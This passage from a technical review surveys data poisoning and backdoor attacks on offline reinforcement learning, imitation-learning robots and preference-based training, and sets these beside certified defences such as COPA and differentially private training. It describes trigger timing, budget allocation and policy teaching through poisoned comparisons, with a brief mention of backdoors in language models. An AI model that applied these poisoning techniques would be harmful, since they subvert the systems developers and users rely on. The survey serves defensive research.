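Gong and colleagues conclude that none of the learners is immune. That is a fair summary, but the effect varied widely, and IQL lost little on the driving task. The averages also include agents that had never learned the task. One of them, an offline version of soft actor-critic, had a return of −300 on HalfCheetah before the trigger appeared, so its percentage loss means little.

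The trigger did much more damage when it was shown on consecutive steps. Showing it on 20 separate steps of a 1,000-step episode lowered the average return on Walker2d by 14.9%, while showing it for 20 steps in a row lowered it by 64.7%. A robot can often recover from one bad action, but 20 in a row may leave it unable to recover.

Further training on clean data did not remove the backdoor. Gong and colleagues trained the poisoned agents on clean data for another 10% of the original training time, and their performance when the trigger was present improved by at most 8.1% on any task.

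Detection worked in some cases. One standard method groups the network's internal responses to the records and flags an unusually small group. It missed most of the poisoned records in the robot logs. In the driving log, it identified them perfectly when the learner was CQL and almost perfectly when it was IQL or TD3+BC, but it found few or none with four of the other learners. A developer could therefore screen a dataset with several learners, including ones they do not plan to deploy.

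Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *CS-GBA*, claim to outperform BAFFLE at a poisoning rate of 5%, half of BAFFLE's. Their attacker trains a value network on the clean log and poisons the records where the network's predictions are least accurate. The trigger combines sensor readings that are individually normal but rarely occur together. The bad actions stay close to logged ones so that a pessimistic learner does not reject them as unfamiliar. The work is a technical report that tests the attack on CQL, IQL and BCQ with the same three simulated robots.

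### Robots that learn from demonstrations

Many robots learn by copying demonstrations, without any rewards. Kalra, Datta and colleagues (2025), in *Dataset Poisoning Attacks on Behavioral Cloning Policies*, showed that an attacker can plant a backdoor in a dataset of demonstrations without changing any actions. Using a car-racing simulator, they added a small red patch to some of the images in which the demonstrator was accelerating, so the policy learned to associate the patch with accelerating.

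The attack altered 5% of the frames in which the demonstrator accelerated, or 2.31% of the dataset. The poisoned policy then accelerated in 96% of the images that contained the patch, compared with 31% for a policy trained on clean data. Without the patch, the poisoned policy earned a reward of 839, almost the same as the clean policy's 841. The recorded actions still matched what the demonstrator did, so checking them would reveal no errors.

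Again, the damage depended on when the trigger appeared. Kalra and colleagues allowed the attacker to show it in 100 frames. Showing it at random moments lowered the average reward only from 833 to 795. When they instead showed it at moments when the policy assigned a very high probability to an action other than accelerating, such as turning on a sharp bend, the average reward fell to about −4,700 (standard error about 1,200). Timing the trigger this way requires the attacker to see the policy's action probabilities while the car is driving. With a less visible patch of random noise, well-timed triggers lowered the reward only from 858 to 577.

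Recent work has moved to vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements:

- *AttackVLA* (2025) trains a model to carry out a long sequence of actions of the attacker's choice when a particular object and a particular phrase both appear. It uses simulation and a physical robot.
- *State Backdoor* (2026) uses real-world recordings of five tasks, such as opening a drawer and inserting a peg. Each task has 100 recordings and the poisoning rate is 10%, so the attacker needs about 10 poisoned recordings per task. An attack counts as successful if the robot fails at its task.
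- *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026) lowers the poisoning rate to 1% and reports sustained control of a real robot. Its attacker designs the trigger with direct access to a copy of the policy.

These studies show that backdoors also work beyond simulated robots. However, the studies concern imitation learning, so they do not test the value estimates and penalties used in offline reinforcement learning.

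### Where the budget goes

Like the adversary in the lower bound, these attackers concentrate their changes where they most affect the policy, so the damage is greater than the fraction of altered records in the dataset suggests. In a backdoor attack, nearly every record that contains the trigger is poisoned, whatever the overall poisoning rate, so the learner has almost no clean data about what to do when the trigger appears.

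A backdoor is therefore a form of invented coverage. BAFFLE poisons about 100,000 records, or 10% of the HalfCheetah log, compared with the 400 forged records in the first section.

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tried to separate the effect of choosing the right records from that of choosing harmful changes. In one test on Walker2d, CQL's return was 3,718 on the clean log, and different attacks reduced it to:

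- 3,152 with random noise in randomly chosen records
- 2,129 with harmful changes to randomly chosen records
- 929 with harmful changes to the records that a value network predicted worst
- 681 when the size of each change was also proportional to the prediction error.

IQL was much less sensitive, with its return falling from 1,779 to 1,197 under the last of these attacks. The ordering supports the idea that the choice of records matters, but the results cover only one robot and include no measure of variation between runs. Qiu and colleagues also say that their changes evade detection, but they don't present a detection test.

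### What the attackers needed

Several of these papers call their attacks "black-box", which usually means only that the attacker does not know the victim's algorithm. Most of the attackers still have the whole dataset and train their own models.

| Study | What the attacker changes | Access and models | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | Rewards | Full log and the victim's exact algorithm | The smallest change that succeeds |
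| Xu and colleagues | Rewards | Full log, with policies trained by the attacker | Limits on each change and on the total |
| Zhou and colleagues | States and actions | From 1% of the log to all of it, with a trained agent for the stronger version | 1% of the data in the main test |
| Gong and colleagues | States, actions and rewards | Full log, a trained agent and the ability to show the trigger | 10% of records |
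| Zhao and colleagues | States, actions and rewards | Full log, a trained value network and the ability to show the trigger | 5% of records |
| Kalra and colleagues | Images | Full log and the ability to show the trigger, plus action probabilities to time it | 2.31% of records |

These requirements are modest for a public dataset, because anyone can download the log and train an agent on it. The main obstacle is getting the altered version to a developer. A company's private log is harder to attack, and a contributor who supplies a small part of it would most resemble the limited-access attacker of Zhou and colleagues.

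A backdoor also needs someone to present the trigger. A sticker on the road could be the trigger for a car with a camera, but BAFFLE's robot triggers would require the attacker to control the robot's velocity readings. An attacker who could do that could probably cause harm without a backdoor.

Except for the work on demonstrations, the neural experiments all use the same three simulated robots. Two of the studies add one driving task, and both found smaller losses on it. The attacks mostly target standard offline learners, and none in the main experiments targets RIQL or UWMSG, the methods from the previous section designed for corrupted data. Zhou and colleagues describe defences against their kind of attack as largely unexplored. In their one detection test, an anomaly detector performed about as badly on poisoned data as on clean data.

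In all of these experiments, including those on physical robots, the researchers poisoned the data themselves. The malicious dataset provider in BAFFLE is hypothetical. The results are therefore evidence of what an attacker could do with a given level of access, but not of how often anyone has poisoned a deployed system's training data.

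## What can be certified against a limited number of poisoned trajectories?

A policy that withstands every attack tried so far may still fail against a new one. A certificate proves that no attack poisoning up to a stated number of trajectories can make the policy fail. The guarantees for algorithms such as R-LSVI contain unknown constants and assume a particular kind of environment, whereas a certificate gives an actual number for one trained policy, though these numbers have been small so far.

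### Splitting the log and taking a vote

Wu and colleagues describe COPA as the first framework to compute such certificates for offline reinforcement learning. It divides the trajectories into partitions by a fixed rule and trains a separate policy, called a sub-policy, on each. For Atari video games, the rule adds up all the pixel values in a trajectory, divides the sum by the number of partitions, and uses the remainder to choose the partition. In each state, the sub-policies vote and the agent takes the action with the most votes. A fixed order of the actions settles ties.

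Adding or removing one trajectory can therefore change at most one vote. If an attacker makes K such changes, the worst outcome is that K sub-policies switch from the winning action to the runner-up, which closes the gap between them by 2K. The certified size for that state is

K = ⌊(n₁ − n₂ − t)/2⌋,

where n₁ and n₂ are the votes for the winner and the runner-up, and t is 1 if the runner-up would win a tie and 0 otherwise.

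Suppose 50 sub-policies control a car, and 35 vote to brake, 10 to continue and 5 to swerve. Braking leads by 25 votes, so the decision is certified against K = 12 changes to the dataset, each of which can switch at most one vote. If 12 votes switch from braking to continuing, braking still wins 23 to 22, but a thirteenth switch would make the car continue. Replacing a trajectory counts as two changes, so the certificate covers six replacements, or 0.06% of a dataset of 10,000 trajectories.

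This calculation assumes that one bad trajectory can control a sub-policy. Wu and colleagues prove that no larger certificate is possible without knowing more about the learning algorithm. Their proof uses a learner that repeats the action that earned the highest reward in the nearest recorded state, so a single forged trajectory with a huge reward can control it. Changing a realistic learner's vote might take many bad trajectories per partition, so the policy may tolerate much more poisoning than the certificate guarantees.

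### Why more data does not raise the certified fraction

With 50 sub-policies, COPA can certify against at most 25 changes, however large the log. To certify against 100 replaced trajectories in a log of 10,000, it has to cover 200 changes. This requires a margin of 400 votes, and so at least 400 sub-policies, each trained on about 25 trajectories.

Covering a replaced fraction ε of N trajectories takes at least 4εN partitions, which leaves at most 1/(4ε) trajectories in each. For ε = 1%, that is 25 trajectories, whether the log has ten thousand or ten million. The certifiable fraction therefore depends on how few trajectories the algorithm can learn from.

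In the experiments, the partitions were large enough that this hardly mattered. The log for the game Freeway had 121,892 trajectories, or about 2,400 for each of 50 partitions. Raising the number of partitions from 30 to 50 increased the average certified size from 9.9 to 16.8 with no loss of reward. But even the maximum of 25 changes is only 0.02% of that log.

### Bottleneck states

Sub-policies often agree for most of an episode and disagree at a few critical moments. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to keep a ball in play, the direction of the paddle matters most just before the ball arrives. Wu and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if the sub-policies disagree there even though the best action is the same as in the preceding states.

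A high average certificate can be misleading if even one step has a low certificate. Suppose 999 steps of an episode are each certified against 20 poisoned trajectories and one step is certified against none. The average is 19.98, but a single poisoned trajectory could change the action at the weak step and send the agent into states that the original run never visited. In a deterministic environment with a fixed start, the whole episode is certified only up to the smallest certified size among its steps.

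One remedy is to count votes over the last W states, not just the current one. In an example from the paper, six sub-policies split three against three in the current state, so the fixed order picks the action and the certified size is zero. Over the last seven states, that action leads by 36 votes to 6. Taking over a sub-policy that voted for the leader all seven times moves seven votes to the rival, which reduces the margin of 30 by 14. Taking over two reduces it by only 28, so the certified size rises to 2.

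A window of fixed length may not suit every state, so a third voting scheme chooses the length at each step, up to a limit, to maximize the average margin. An attacker can influence that choice. In the same example, poisoning two sub-policies makes the scheme switch to a window of one state, where the other action now leads five to one, so the certified size is 1.

The table gives the results for 50 sub-policies trained with DQN, a standard value-learning algorithm. Highway is a driving simulator. Each pair of numbers gives the average reward without poisoning, followed by the average certified size.

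| Environment | Reward, one policy trained on the whole log | Vote on current state | Vote over last 4 states | Adaptive window, up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 12.0 | 11.0 / 16.8 | 11.7 / 17.2 | 11.9 / 16.9 |
| Breakout | 97.6 | 60.3 / 2.1 | 15.0 / 1.9 | 45.0 / 1.6 |
| Highway | 28.9 | 29.1 / 7.2 | 13.4 / 6.3 | 22.5 / 6.3 |

Voting over time helped slightly in Freeway, where the right action is usually to keep moving forward. In the other two environments it lowered both numbers. A good driver in Highway has to change actions often. The policy that voted on the current state changed actions in 56% of steps, but voting over a four-state window cut this to 26% and halved the reward.

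The certificate for Breakout covers about two changes, enough for one replaced trajectory in a log of 209,049. The fall in reward from 97.6 to 60.3 is uncertain because the single policy's reward had a standard deviation of 117 over 20 runs.

Wu and colleagues also report that QR-DQN and C51, which predict the distribution of future rewards instead of only its mean, give stronger certificates than DQN, but the average results only partly support this. When the sub-policies vote on the current state, all three algorithms certify about 16.8 changes on average in Freeway. In Highway, C51 certifies 8.0 and DQN 7.2, but QR-DQN only 6.5.

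### From single actions to total reward

COPA's second certificate is a lower bound on the total reward of an episode. The bound holds for every policy that COPA could have trained after at most K changes to the log. It is harder to compute than a vote margin because one changed action leads to new states, where the poisoned sub-policies may change the action again.

The method first determines which actions an attacker could make win in a given state. Suppose three actions have 10, 9 and 1 votes, ties go to the earlier action, and K is 5, so the attacker can switch at most five votes. The second action can win if one vote switches to it from the first. The third can reach at most six votes, so it can win only if the first and second both fall to five or fewer. That would mean removing nine votes from them, which is more than the attacker can switch.

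The search then proceeds as follows:

1. With K = 0, run the policy once in the environment and record its reward.
2. Raise K to the next value at which a new action becomes possible somewhere along the paths explored so far.
3. Follow each new branch in the environment to the end of the episode, branching again wherever more than one action is possible.
4. Take the lowest reward on any branch as the certified reward for this K, then return to step 2.

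Three possible actions at each of 20 steps would produce about 3.5 billion branches. Wu and colleagues therefore limited episodes to 400 steps in Freeway and 75 in Breakout. Within those limits, DQN policies that voted on the current state earned only 4 points in Freeway and 2 in Breakout without any poisoning, so the certificates concern very small rewards. In Highway, the search covered the full 30-step episode.

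Voting over a fixed window adds another difficulty because each sub-policy then casts several votes, possibly for different actions. To make a chosen action win, the attacker has to find K sub-policies whose combined votes include enough of the votes for every rival action. This resembles the set cover problem, which asks whether a few sets can together contain every item on a list. Wu and colleagues prove that computing the exact set of possible actions is NP-complete, so no known method does it efficiently in all cases. They instead use a larger set that is easy to compute, which keeps the certified reward valid but may make it lower than necessary.

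The search can be too conservative over whole episodes, even with votes on the current state alone, where the set of actions is exact. Suppose there are five sub-policies and K is 1. Sub-policies 1, 2 and 3 form the majority at one step, 1, 4 and 5 at the next, and 2, 4 and 5 at a third. Switching any member of a majority overturns it, so the search includes the case where all three decisions are overturned. But an attacker who controlled one sub-policy could overturn at most two of them, because no sub-policy belongs to all three majorities.

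### Certificates from noisy training

Liu and colleagues limit the influence of each trajectory by adding noise during training, so they do not need to partition the log. They use differential privacy, a technique designed to stop a trained model from revealing any one person's data. Let M be a randomised training algorithm, and let D and D′ be datasets that differ by one change. Differential privacy requires that, for every set S of possible policies,

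Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ρ × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

A small ρ means that one change can hardly alter the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. (Privacy researchers usually write ε instead of ρ.)

To protect against poisoned trajectories, each training round does the following:

1. Pick a random batch of trajectories.
2. For each one, train a copy of the current network on that trajectory alone and record how its weights change.
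3. Shrink any change that is larger than a fixed limit.
4. Average the changes, add Gaussian noise in proportion to the limit, and update the network.

A poisoned trajectory can shift the weights by no more than the limit, and the noise partly masks that shift. A similar procedure that limits gradients and adds noise to them protects against the poisoning of single transitions.

The expected return can be written as the sum, over all reward levels, of the probability of exceeding each level. Applying the privacy inequality to each of these probabilities gives a certificate for the whole policy:

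J(poisoned) ≥ e^(−ρ) × (J(clean) − bδ),

where J is the expected return and rewards lie between 0 and b. The parameter ρ increases with the number of changes. If each change adds 0.02 and δ is negligible, the certified return falls to half after about 35 changes and to a quarter after about 70. In practice, Liu and colleagues mostly rely on a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which keeps a tighter account of the many noisy updates and gave better certificates in all their tests.

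One method certifies single actions by training 50 policies with different random noise and having them vote. Even if the vote is unanimous, the winning action's true share is only guaranteed to be at least 87% at 99.9% confidence, which leaves up to 13% for any other action. Poisoning can divide the winner's share by e^ρ and multiply another action's share by e^ρ. If ρ grows by 0.02 per change, the two shares would meet after about 48 changes, so the action is certified against up to 47. Unlike COPA's certificate, which holds with certainty, this one has a small probability of failing.

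### What the noise costs and buys

Liu and colleagues compared the two approaches on logs of two million transitions per game. These are their results for DQN:

| Method | Freeway reward | Freeway, average certified size | Breakout reward | Breakout, average certified size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 20.1 | none | 385.4 | none |
| COPA, 50 partitions | 16.4 | 10.1 | 325.7 | 6.6 |
| Low noise | 16.9 | 32.6 | 366.6 | 3.2 |
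| Medium noise | 16.6 | 58.7 | 320.8 | 7.6 |
| High noise | 16.0 | 102.4 | 268.4 | 16.9 |

The comparison is fairest at medium noise, where the rewards are close to COPA's. There, the certified size is almost six times COPA's in Freeway but only slightly larger in Breakout. The advantage in Freeway is even greater when counted in altered trajectories, at about 59 against about five for COPA.

COPA may also have had too little data in this test. The Freeway log contained 976 long trajectories, so each partition had about 20, compared with 2,400 in the original experiments. COPA's average certified size in Freeway fell from 16.8 to 10.1. In Breakout, however, it rose from 2.1 to 6.6, so the amount of data per partition cannot fully explain the differences.

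More noise strengthens the certificate but lowers the reward by an amount that depends on the algorithm. At the highest noise level in Breakout, DQN lost 30% of its reward and C51 lost 74%.

The paper's main comparison is of total reward. In Freeway, the noisy policy keeps at least half of its reward with up to 7.17% of trajectories poisoned, compared with 0.008% for COPA. The paper does not say what the 0.008% is a percentage of. It cannot be the log of 976 trajectories, because 0.008% of that is less than a tenth of one trajectory. If it is COPA's original log, the noisy policy tolerates about 70 poisoned trajectories and COPA about 10. That is a clear improvement, but by a factor of about 7, whereas the ratio of the percentages is about 900.

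The noise-based certificates also apply in settings COPA cannot handle, because COPA needs a finite list of actions to vote on and its reward search needs a deterministic environment. Liu and colleagues certified the total reward of IQL policies for the HalfCheetah robot, which has continuous actions. The noise lowered the policies' clean score from 96.5 to between 83.4 and 90.5, depending on the noise level.

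For the same certified reward, these policies tolerate about ten times as many poisoned transitions as poisoned trajectories. Because each trajectory has a thousand or more transitions, the trajectory certificate covers far more altered transitions, but only if they are concentrated in a few trajectories. At medium noise in Freeway, the average action tolerates 145.5 altered transitions, or 0.007% of the log. An intruder who altered 1,000 transitions scattered across the log would exceed both limits.

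### Stable actions can still be bad ones

A per-state certificate shows that limited poisoning would not have changed an action, but not that the action is good. If all 50 sub-policies have learned to drive straight ahead in every state, every action has the largest certificate that COPA can give, even where driving straight takes the car off the road.

A reward certificate measures performance, but only in the environment used to compute it. COPA's search tries every branch there, and Liu and colleagues ran 500 episodes to estimate the expected return. A games company can do this in a simulator, but a hospital usually cannot. Per-state certificates need only the votes, so a hospital could compute one for each new patient and refer the case to a doctor when the margin is small.

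### If the log is already poisoned

Both papers define their certificates for a clean dataset, but a user who worries about poisoning may have only a poisoned one. The per-state certificates still hold, because the number of changes between two datasets is the same in either direction. If the poisoned dataset is K changes away from the clean one, a certificate of size K computed on the poisoned dataset also covers the clean one, and shows that training on clean data would have led to the same action.

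For total reward, the symmetry gives a different kind of guarantee. A user who can run the policy in the true environment can measure its return directly and does not need a lower bound. The open question is how much the poisoning has cost. Differential privacy limits this as well, since reversing the two datasets gives

J(clean) ≤ e^ρ × J(poisoned) + bδ.

If ρ is 0.69 for the suspected number of changes and δ is negligible, a policy trained on clean data would have earned at most twice the measured return.

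These guarantees hold only if the attack is within the certified size, which the certificate cannot confirm. An attacker who added one effective trajectory to each of COPA's 50 partitions could make every sub-policy vote for the same bad action. Those 50 trajectories would equal 0.04% of the trajectories in the original Freeway log. The user would then see a unanimous vote and a certificate of about 25 changes, the highest possible, for an action the attacker chose.

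## What changes when the data are human preferences or the play of several agents?

The datasets discussed so far record numerical rewards for a single decision-maker. Many datasets instead record which of two attempts a person preferred, because people find comparing attempts easier than scoring each one. Others record several agents at once, such as cars sharing a road, and a policy that does well against the logged drivers may do badly once those drivers adapt to it. In both cases, the learner needs data with broader coverage.

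### From comparisons to a policy

A preference record contains two trajectories, τ⁰ and τ¹, and a label for the better one. Under the usual model, named after Bradley and Terry, a person prefers τ¹ with probability

σ( r(τ¹) − r(τ⁰) ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

and r(τ) is the trajectory's total reward. A difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) first fits a reward function to the labels, then looks for a policy that earns a high fitted reward. In the offline version, the recorded trajectories also have to show what each action leads to.

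Preference labels depend only on the difference in reward between the two trajectories in a pair. If both trajectories in every pair pass through the same corridor, the labels contain no information about the reward for being there, even though the corridor appears in every record. The theory therefore requires the data to cover the feature differences φ(τ¹) − φ(τ⁰), in addition to the usual coverage for estimating transitions.

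Mandal, Nika and colleagues adapted ε-contamination to human preference data in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*. In each corrupted record, the attacker can change the label, the trajectories or both. A false label distorts only the fitted reward, but a false trajectory can also mislead the learner about the environment's dynamics.

### What a false label does

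A preference label has only two possible values, so an attacker cannot use it to insert an extremely large reward. But the learner infers the size of a reward difference from how often people disagree, and a few false labels can change that estimate a great deal.

Suppose 1,000 people compare the same two trajectories, and the true reward difference is 1. About 731 prefer the better one. If an attacker flips 100 of those labels, 631 still favor the better trajectory, and the fitted difference falls to ln(631/369), or 0.54. If the true difference is 10, practically everyone agrees, and the same 100 flips reduce the fitted difference to ln(900/100), or 2.2. A difference of 10 would be visible in these labels only if the share of false labels were below about e⁻¹⁰, or 0.005%.

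Over H steps with rewards of at most 1, two trajectories can differ in total reward by as much as H. The guarantees for preference data therefore contain a factor that grows exponentially with the size of the trajectories' features. Published summaries of the rates omit this factor. Real data can be easier than this worst case if they contain many close comparisons that involve the same features. Analyses of language models often treat a whole answer as one action, so H is 1 and the factor can be much smaller.

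Mandal and colleagues limit the damage by fitting the reward with trimmed maximum likelihood, which alternates between fitting a reward function and keeping the fraction 1 − ε of the comparisons that the current fit explains best. Because an attacker may also have altered the trajectories, the method first rescales the feature differences with a robust covariance estimate and filters out extreme ones.

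Trimming cannot distinguish false labels from honest minority opinions. In the example with a true difference of 1, it would discard 100 of the 369 labels for the worse trajectory, improving the estimate from 0.54 to 0.85. If the attacker had flipped 100 labels in favour of the better trajectory, trimming would raise the estimate from 1.59 to 2.49, further from the true value. The guarantee limits the size of such errors but does not rule them out.

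Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, treat wrong labels as rare outliers, which they attribute to causes such as personal bias, ambiguous context and lack of training. They estimate a correction for each label together with the reward, and penalise the total absolute size of the corrections so most labels receive none. Such a method can identify a false label only if the label conflicts with what the other comparisons imply.

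### Planning with an uncertain reward

With uniform coverage, the fitted reward parameters are close to the true ones. The learner can then pass the fitted reward to a robust offline method such as R-LSVI, and the reward error adds to that method's own loss. Mandal and colleagues prove a corruption term of order ε^(1−o(1)), which stands for ε × exp(√ln(1/ε)). Under weaker coverage, their rates are √ε or ε^(1/4), depending on the method. Ignoring all other factors, the three rates compare as follows:

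| ε | ε × exp(√ln(1/ε)) | √ε | ε^(1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8.6% | 10% | 32% |
| 0.01% | 0.21% | 1% | 10% |
| 0.0001% | 0.004% | 0.1% | 3.2% |

Without uniform coverage, very different reward functions can fit the labels almost equally well. The learner keeps every reward function whose fit is within some margin of the best, where the margin grows with ε, and plans for the worst of them, as CR-PMLE does with transition models. R-LSVI also subtracts a penalty for uncertain transitions, so the method is pessimistic about both rewards and transitions.

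The learner measures each policy's return relative to that of a reference policy. Otherwise the worst-case reward function could be one that lowers every trajectory's reward equally, which would not help the learner compare policies.

To find the worst reward function, the learner needs to know how the best achievable return changes with the reward parameters. R-LSVI is a zero-order oracle: it returns a policy and an estimate of its value, but not this slope. Mandal and colleagues estimate the slope by running R-LSVI on many slightly different reward functions and comparing the values.

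This reduces accuracy. If each value has an error f and the reward parameters move by a distance μ, the slope has an error of about f/μ. A larger μ reduces this error but averages the slope over a wider region, and the best choice of μ leaves an error of order √f. Under single-policy coverage, f is of order √ε, so the final rate is ε^(1/4). The method also needs about H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ calls to R-LSVI. With 10 steps, 10 features and ε = 1%, that is about three trillion calls, ignoring constants.

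A first-order oracle also returns the slope. In a linear problem, the slope is the average feature vector along the policy's trajectories, and Mandal and colleagues designed a robust offline method to estimate it. Using the slope improves the rate to √ε and reduces the number of calls to order 1/ε, or about 100 in the example. The method requires an additional coverage condition, which limits the target policy's average features relative to the data's covariance, so part of the improvement may come from the stronger assumption.

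### When an opponent can respond

In a two-player zero-sum Markov game, both players choose an action at each step, and one player's gain is the other's loss. The return against the logged opponent is a poor measure of a strategy, because a new opponent could exploit its weaknesses. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* therefore uses the equilibrium gap. For a strategy π of the player who maximises the return and a strategy ν of the one who minimises it, the gap is

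(best return anyone could achieve against ν) − (worst return an opponent could force on π).

The gap is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing strategy alone.

For a single agent, covering one good policy is enough. In a game, it is not enough to cover one equilibrium. Take a single decision in which the log covers only two of the four joint actions:

| Return to the first player | Second player picks b₁ | Second player picks b₂ |
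|---|---|---|
| First player picks a₁ | 0.5 | not in the log |
| First player picks a₂ | not in the log | 0.5 |

If the missing returns are 1 at the top right and 0 at the bottom left, the equilibrium is (a₁, b₁). If they are swapped, it is (a₂, b₂). The log covers the equilibrium in both games, but the learner cannot tell from it which game is the true one. If the learner plays a₁ with probability p and b₁ with probability q, its gap is 1 − (p + q)/2 in the first game and (p + q)/2 in the second. The two gaps add up to 1, so the gap is at least 0.5 in one of the games, however large the log is.

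The missing condition, unilateral coverage, requires the log to also cover what happens when either player alone departs from the equilibrium. If each player has 10 actions and uses only one of them at equilibrium, the log must cover 19 of the 100 joint actions instead of one.

Unilateral coverage gives an attacker more targets, because departures from good play may be rare in a log. Suppose the two cells that were missing in the example each supply 1% of the records. An attacker with ε = 2% can swap their returns and make the first game look identical to the second. A single-agent learner can avoid actions with little support in the data, but in a game the opponent chooses whether to use the rarely seen action.

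The lower bound for these games is of order Hdε, as in the single-agent case, but d can be larger because the features describe joint actions. With 50 states and two players who each have 4 actions, a full table has 800 entries, compared with 200 for a single agent.

The robust algorithm estimates each joint action's value twice, with a low estimate for one player and a high estimate for the other. It subtracts a penalty from the low estimate, adds one to the high estimate, and solves a small zero-sum game in each state. If the corrupted log still has uniform coverage, no penalty is needed and the corruption term is of order H²dε, a factor of H smaller than in the R-LSVI theorem. This supports the earlier suspicion that one of that theorem's factors of H is avoidable.

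If only the clean data have unilateral coverage, the corruption term is of order H²d^(3/2)√ε. The same paper improves this to H²d³ε when every feature vector has at least a certain length. The improved bound uses a penalty that contains Λ⁻², like the older penalty that could become very large for ordinary records. With 10 steps and 20 features, the linear bound is below the maximum return for up to about 12 corrupted records in a million, compared with about one for the square-root bound.

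This result does not settle whether a single agent can achieve a rate linear in ε when the data cover only one good policy. A game in which the second player has only one action is a single-agent problem, but unilateral coverage then requires the data to cover every policy of the first player.

### Several agents with their own preferences

Nika and colleagues (2026) study human preferences and multiple agents together. Each record has two joint trajectories and n labels, one for each agent, and corrupting one record can falsify all n labels. The equilibrium gap is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing its own strategy, so the bounds grow with n.

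Under uniform coverage, the learner considers every reward parameter within a certain distance of the robust estimate. The lowest reward in this set for a joint action is the fitted reward minus that distance times the length of the feature vector, so reward error becomes an explicit penalty at each step. The corruption term is nearly linear in ε, but the full theorem contains a factor of about e^H, which is about 22,000 for H = 10 steps.

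Under unilateral coverage, the rate is √ε. The learner needs the gradient of the gap to search for the reward function that maximizes it. Nika and colleagues replace this gradient with the difference between the average features of the two policies that generated the data. This difference does not depend on the current reward estimate, so every step of the search moves in the same direction. The proof uses coverage to bound the resulting error.

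Both methods then have to compare every combination of the agents' policies, which is feasible only for tiny problems. A third method finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which a shared random signal recommends an action to each agent and no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore it. Agents can learn such an equilibrium by repeatedly shifting probability towards actions that would have done better. After T rounds, this adds an error of order Hn²/T. The method runs in quasi-polynomial time, which is slightly slower than polynomial.

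The table gives the main corruption terms without constants, logarithms, coverage factors or the exponential factor for preferences.

| Data and goal | Coverage of the clean data | Corruption term | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, one agent | Uniform | (H³ + √(Hd)) ε^(1−o(1)) | One call to R-LSVI |
| Preferences, one agent | Single-policy | H²d√ε + H^(5/4)d^(3/4)ε^(1/4) | About H^(3/2)d⁵/ε³ calls |
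| Preferences, one agent | Single-policy and bounded average features | H²d^(3/2)√ε | About 1/ε calls to a first-order oracle |
| Rewards, two-player zero-sum game | Unilateral | H²d^(3/2)√ε | One backward pass |
| Preferences, n agents, Nash equilibrium | Uniform | Hn ε^(1−o(1)) | Intractable |
| Preferences, n agents, Nash equilibrium | Unilateral | H^(5/2)nd^(3/4)√ε | Intractable |
| Preferences, n agents, coarse correlated equilibrium | Unilateral | H^(5/2)nd^(3/4)√ε | Quasi-polynomial |

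The recurring √ε is only weak evidence that weaker coverage makes the problem harder, because the three papers behind the table share proof techniques and four co-authors (Nika, Mandal, Singla and Radanović). As in the single-agent case, no known lower bound rules out a better rate.

### Installing a policy through comparisons

In *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025) study how many comparisons an attacker would have to add to make a learner adopt a chosen policy. They assume the attacker knows the environment and the learner, and can produce a pair of answers with any desired difference in features.

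First suppose that there are no honest data. The learner fits reward parameters ω by logistic regression, with a penalty of (λ/2)‖ω‖² on their size. If the attacker supplies m identical comparisons, each with a fitted reward difference x, the fit settles where

m × x/(1 + eˣ) = λ‖ω‖².

The fraction x/(1 + eˣ) is largest at x = 1.28, where it equals about 0.28. The attacker therefore needs about 3.6 × λ‖ω†‖² comparisons, where ω† is a reward that makes the target policy optimal. With λ = 1 and ‖ω†‖ = 5, that is about 90 comparisons. Comparisons with a much larger difference are less useful, because the fitted model already predicts their labels.

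Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the policy without a reward model, by making preferred answers more likely relative to rejected ones than they are under a reference policy. With no honest data, the attacker needs about 3.6 × λD² comparisons, where D is the distance between the parameters of the target and reference policies. Nika and colleagues conclude that DPO becomes less susceptible than reward-model RLHF as the target moves further from the reference.

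Part of this difference comes from how the penalties are scaled. Let β be how strongly both methods hold the policy near the reference. If the reward model and the policy use the same features, then ‖ω†‖ = βD, and a penalty of λ in DPO has the same effect as a penalty of λ/β² on the reward parameters. With β = 0.1 and the same λ, DPO's penalty is effectively 100 times as strong, so an attack on DPO requires 100 times as many poisoned comparisons. If the penalties are equally strong, attacks on the two methods require the same number.

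The comparison is also inconclusive when the honest dataset is large. With 10,000 honest comparisons, λ = 1, D = 100 and ‖ω†‖ = 5, the theory shows that an attack on DPO needs at least about 25,900 added comparisons, and that about 359,000 are enough to attack the reward-model method. An attack on the reward-model method could need far fewer than 359,000, so these bounds do not show which method is easier to poison. They also do not show that a small poisoned fraction would be enough, because 359,000 is almost 36 times the size of the honest dataset.

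### How close this is to language models

Nika and colleagues cite earlier experiments that attacked language models. Wang and others changed the rankings of answers but not their text, and Baumgärtner and others added new preference pairs. Shi and others put trigger words in training prompts, and Rando and Tramèr planted a backdoor meant to work on any prompt. Adding pairs is closest to the policy-teaching theory, and changing rankings is a case of label corruption under ε-contamination.

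The theory, however, assumes a much simpler learner, which fits a linear reward or a log-linear policy to fixed features. Fine-tuning a language model usually changes the features too. An attacker would also have to write an answer whose features differ from another answer's by a chosen amount, which may be hard to do with readable text. Mandal and colleagues report preliminary simulations in a grid world and leave language-model fine-tuning to future work.

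Real annotators may not fit the Bradley–Terry model either. If half of them prefer short answers and half prefer long ones, no single reward function describes both groups. A robust learner that treats the disagreement as corruption would need to assume a very large ε, even though every label is honest.

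## Does robustness to a fixed fraction protect against targeted manipulation?

A guarantee for a corrupted fraction ε protects against targeted attacks that corrupt no more than that fraction of the dataset, but it limits only their effect on average return. An attacker within that budget may still be able to control what the policy does in a rare situation or whenever a particular signal appears.

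### What the guarantee covers

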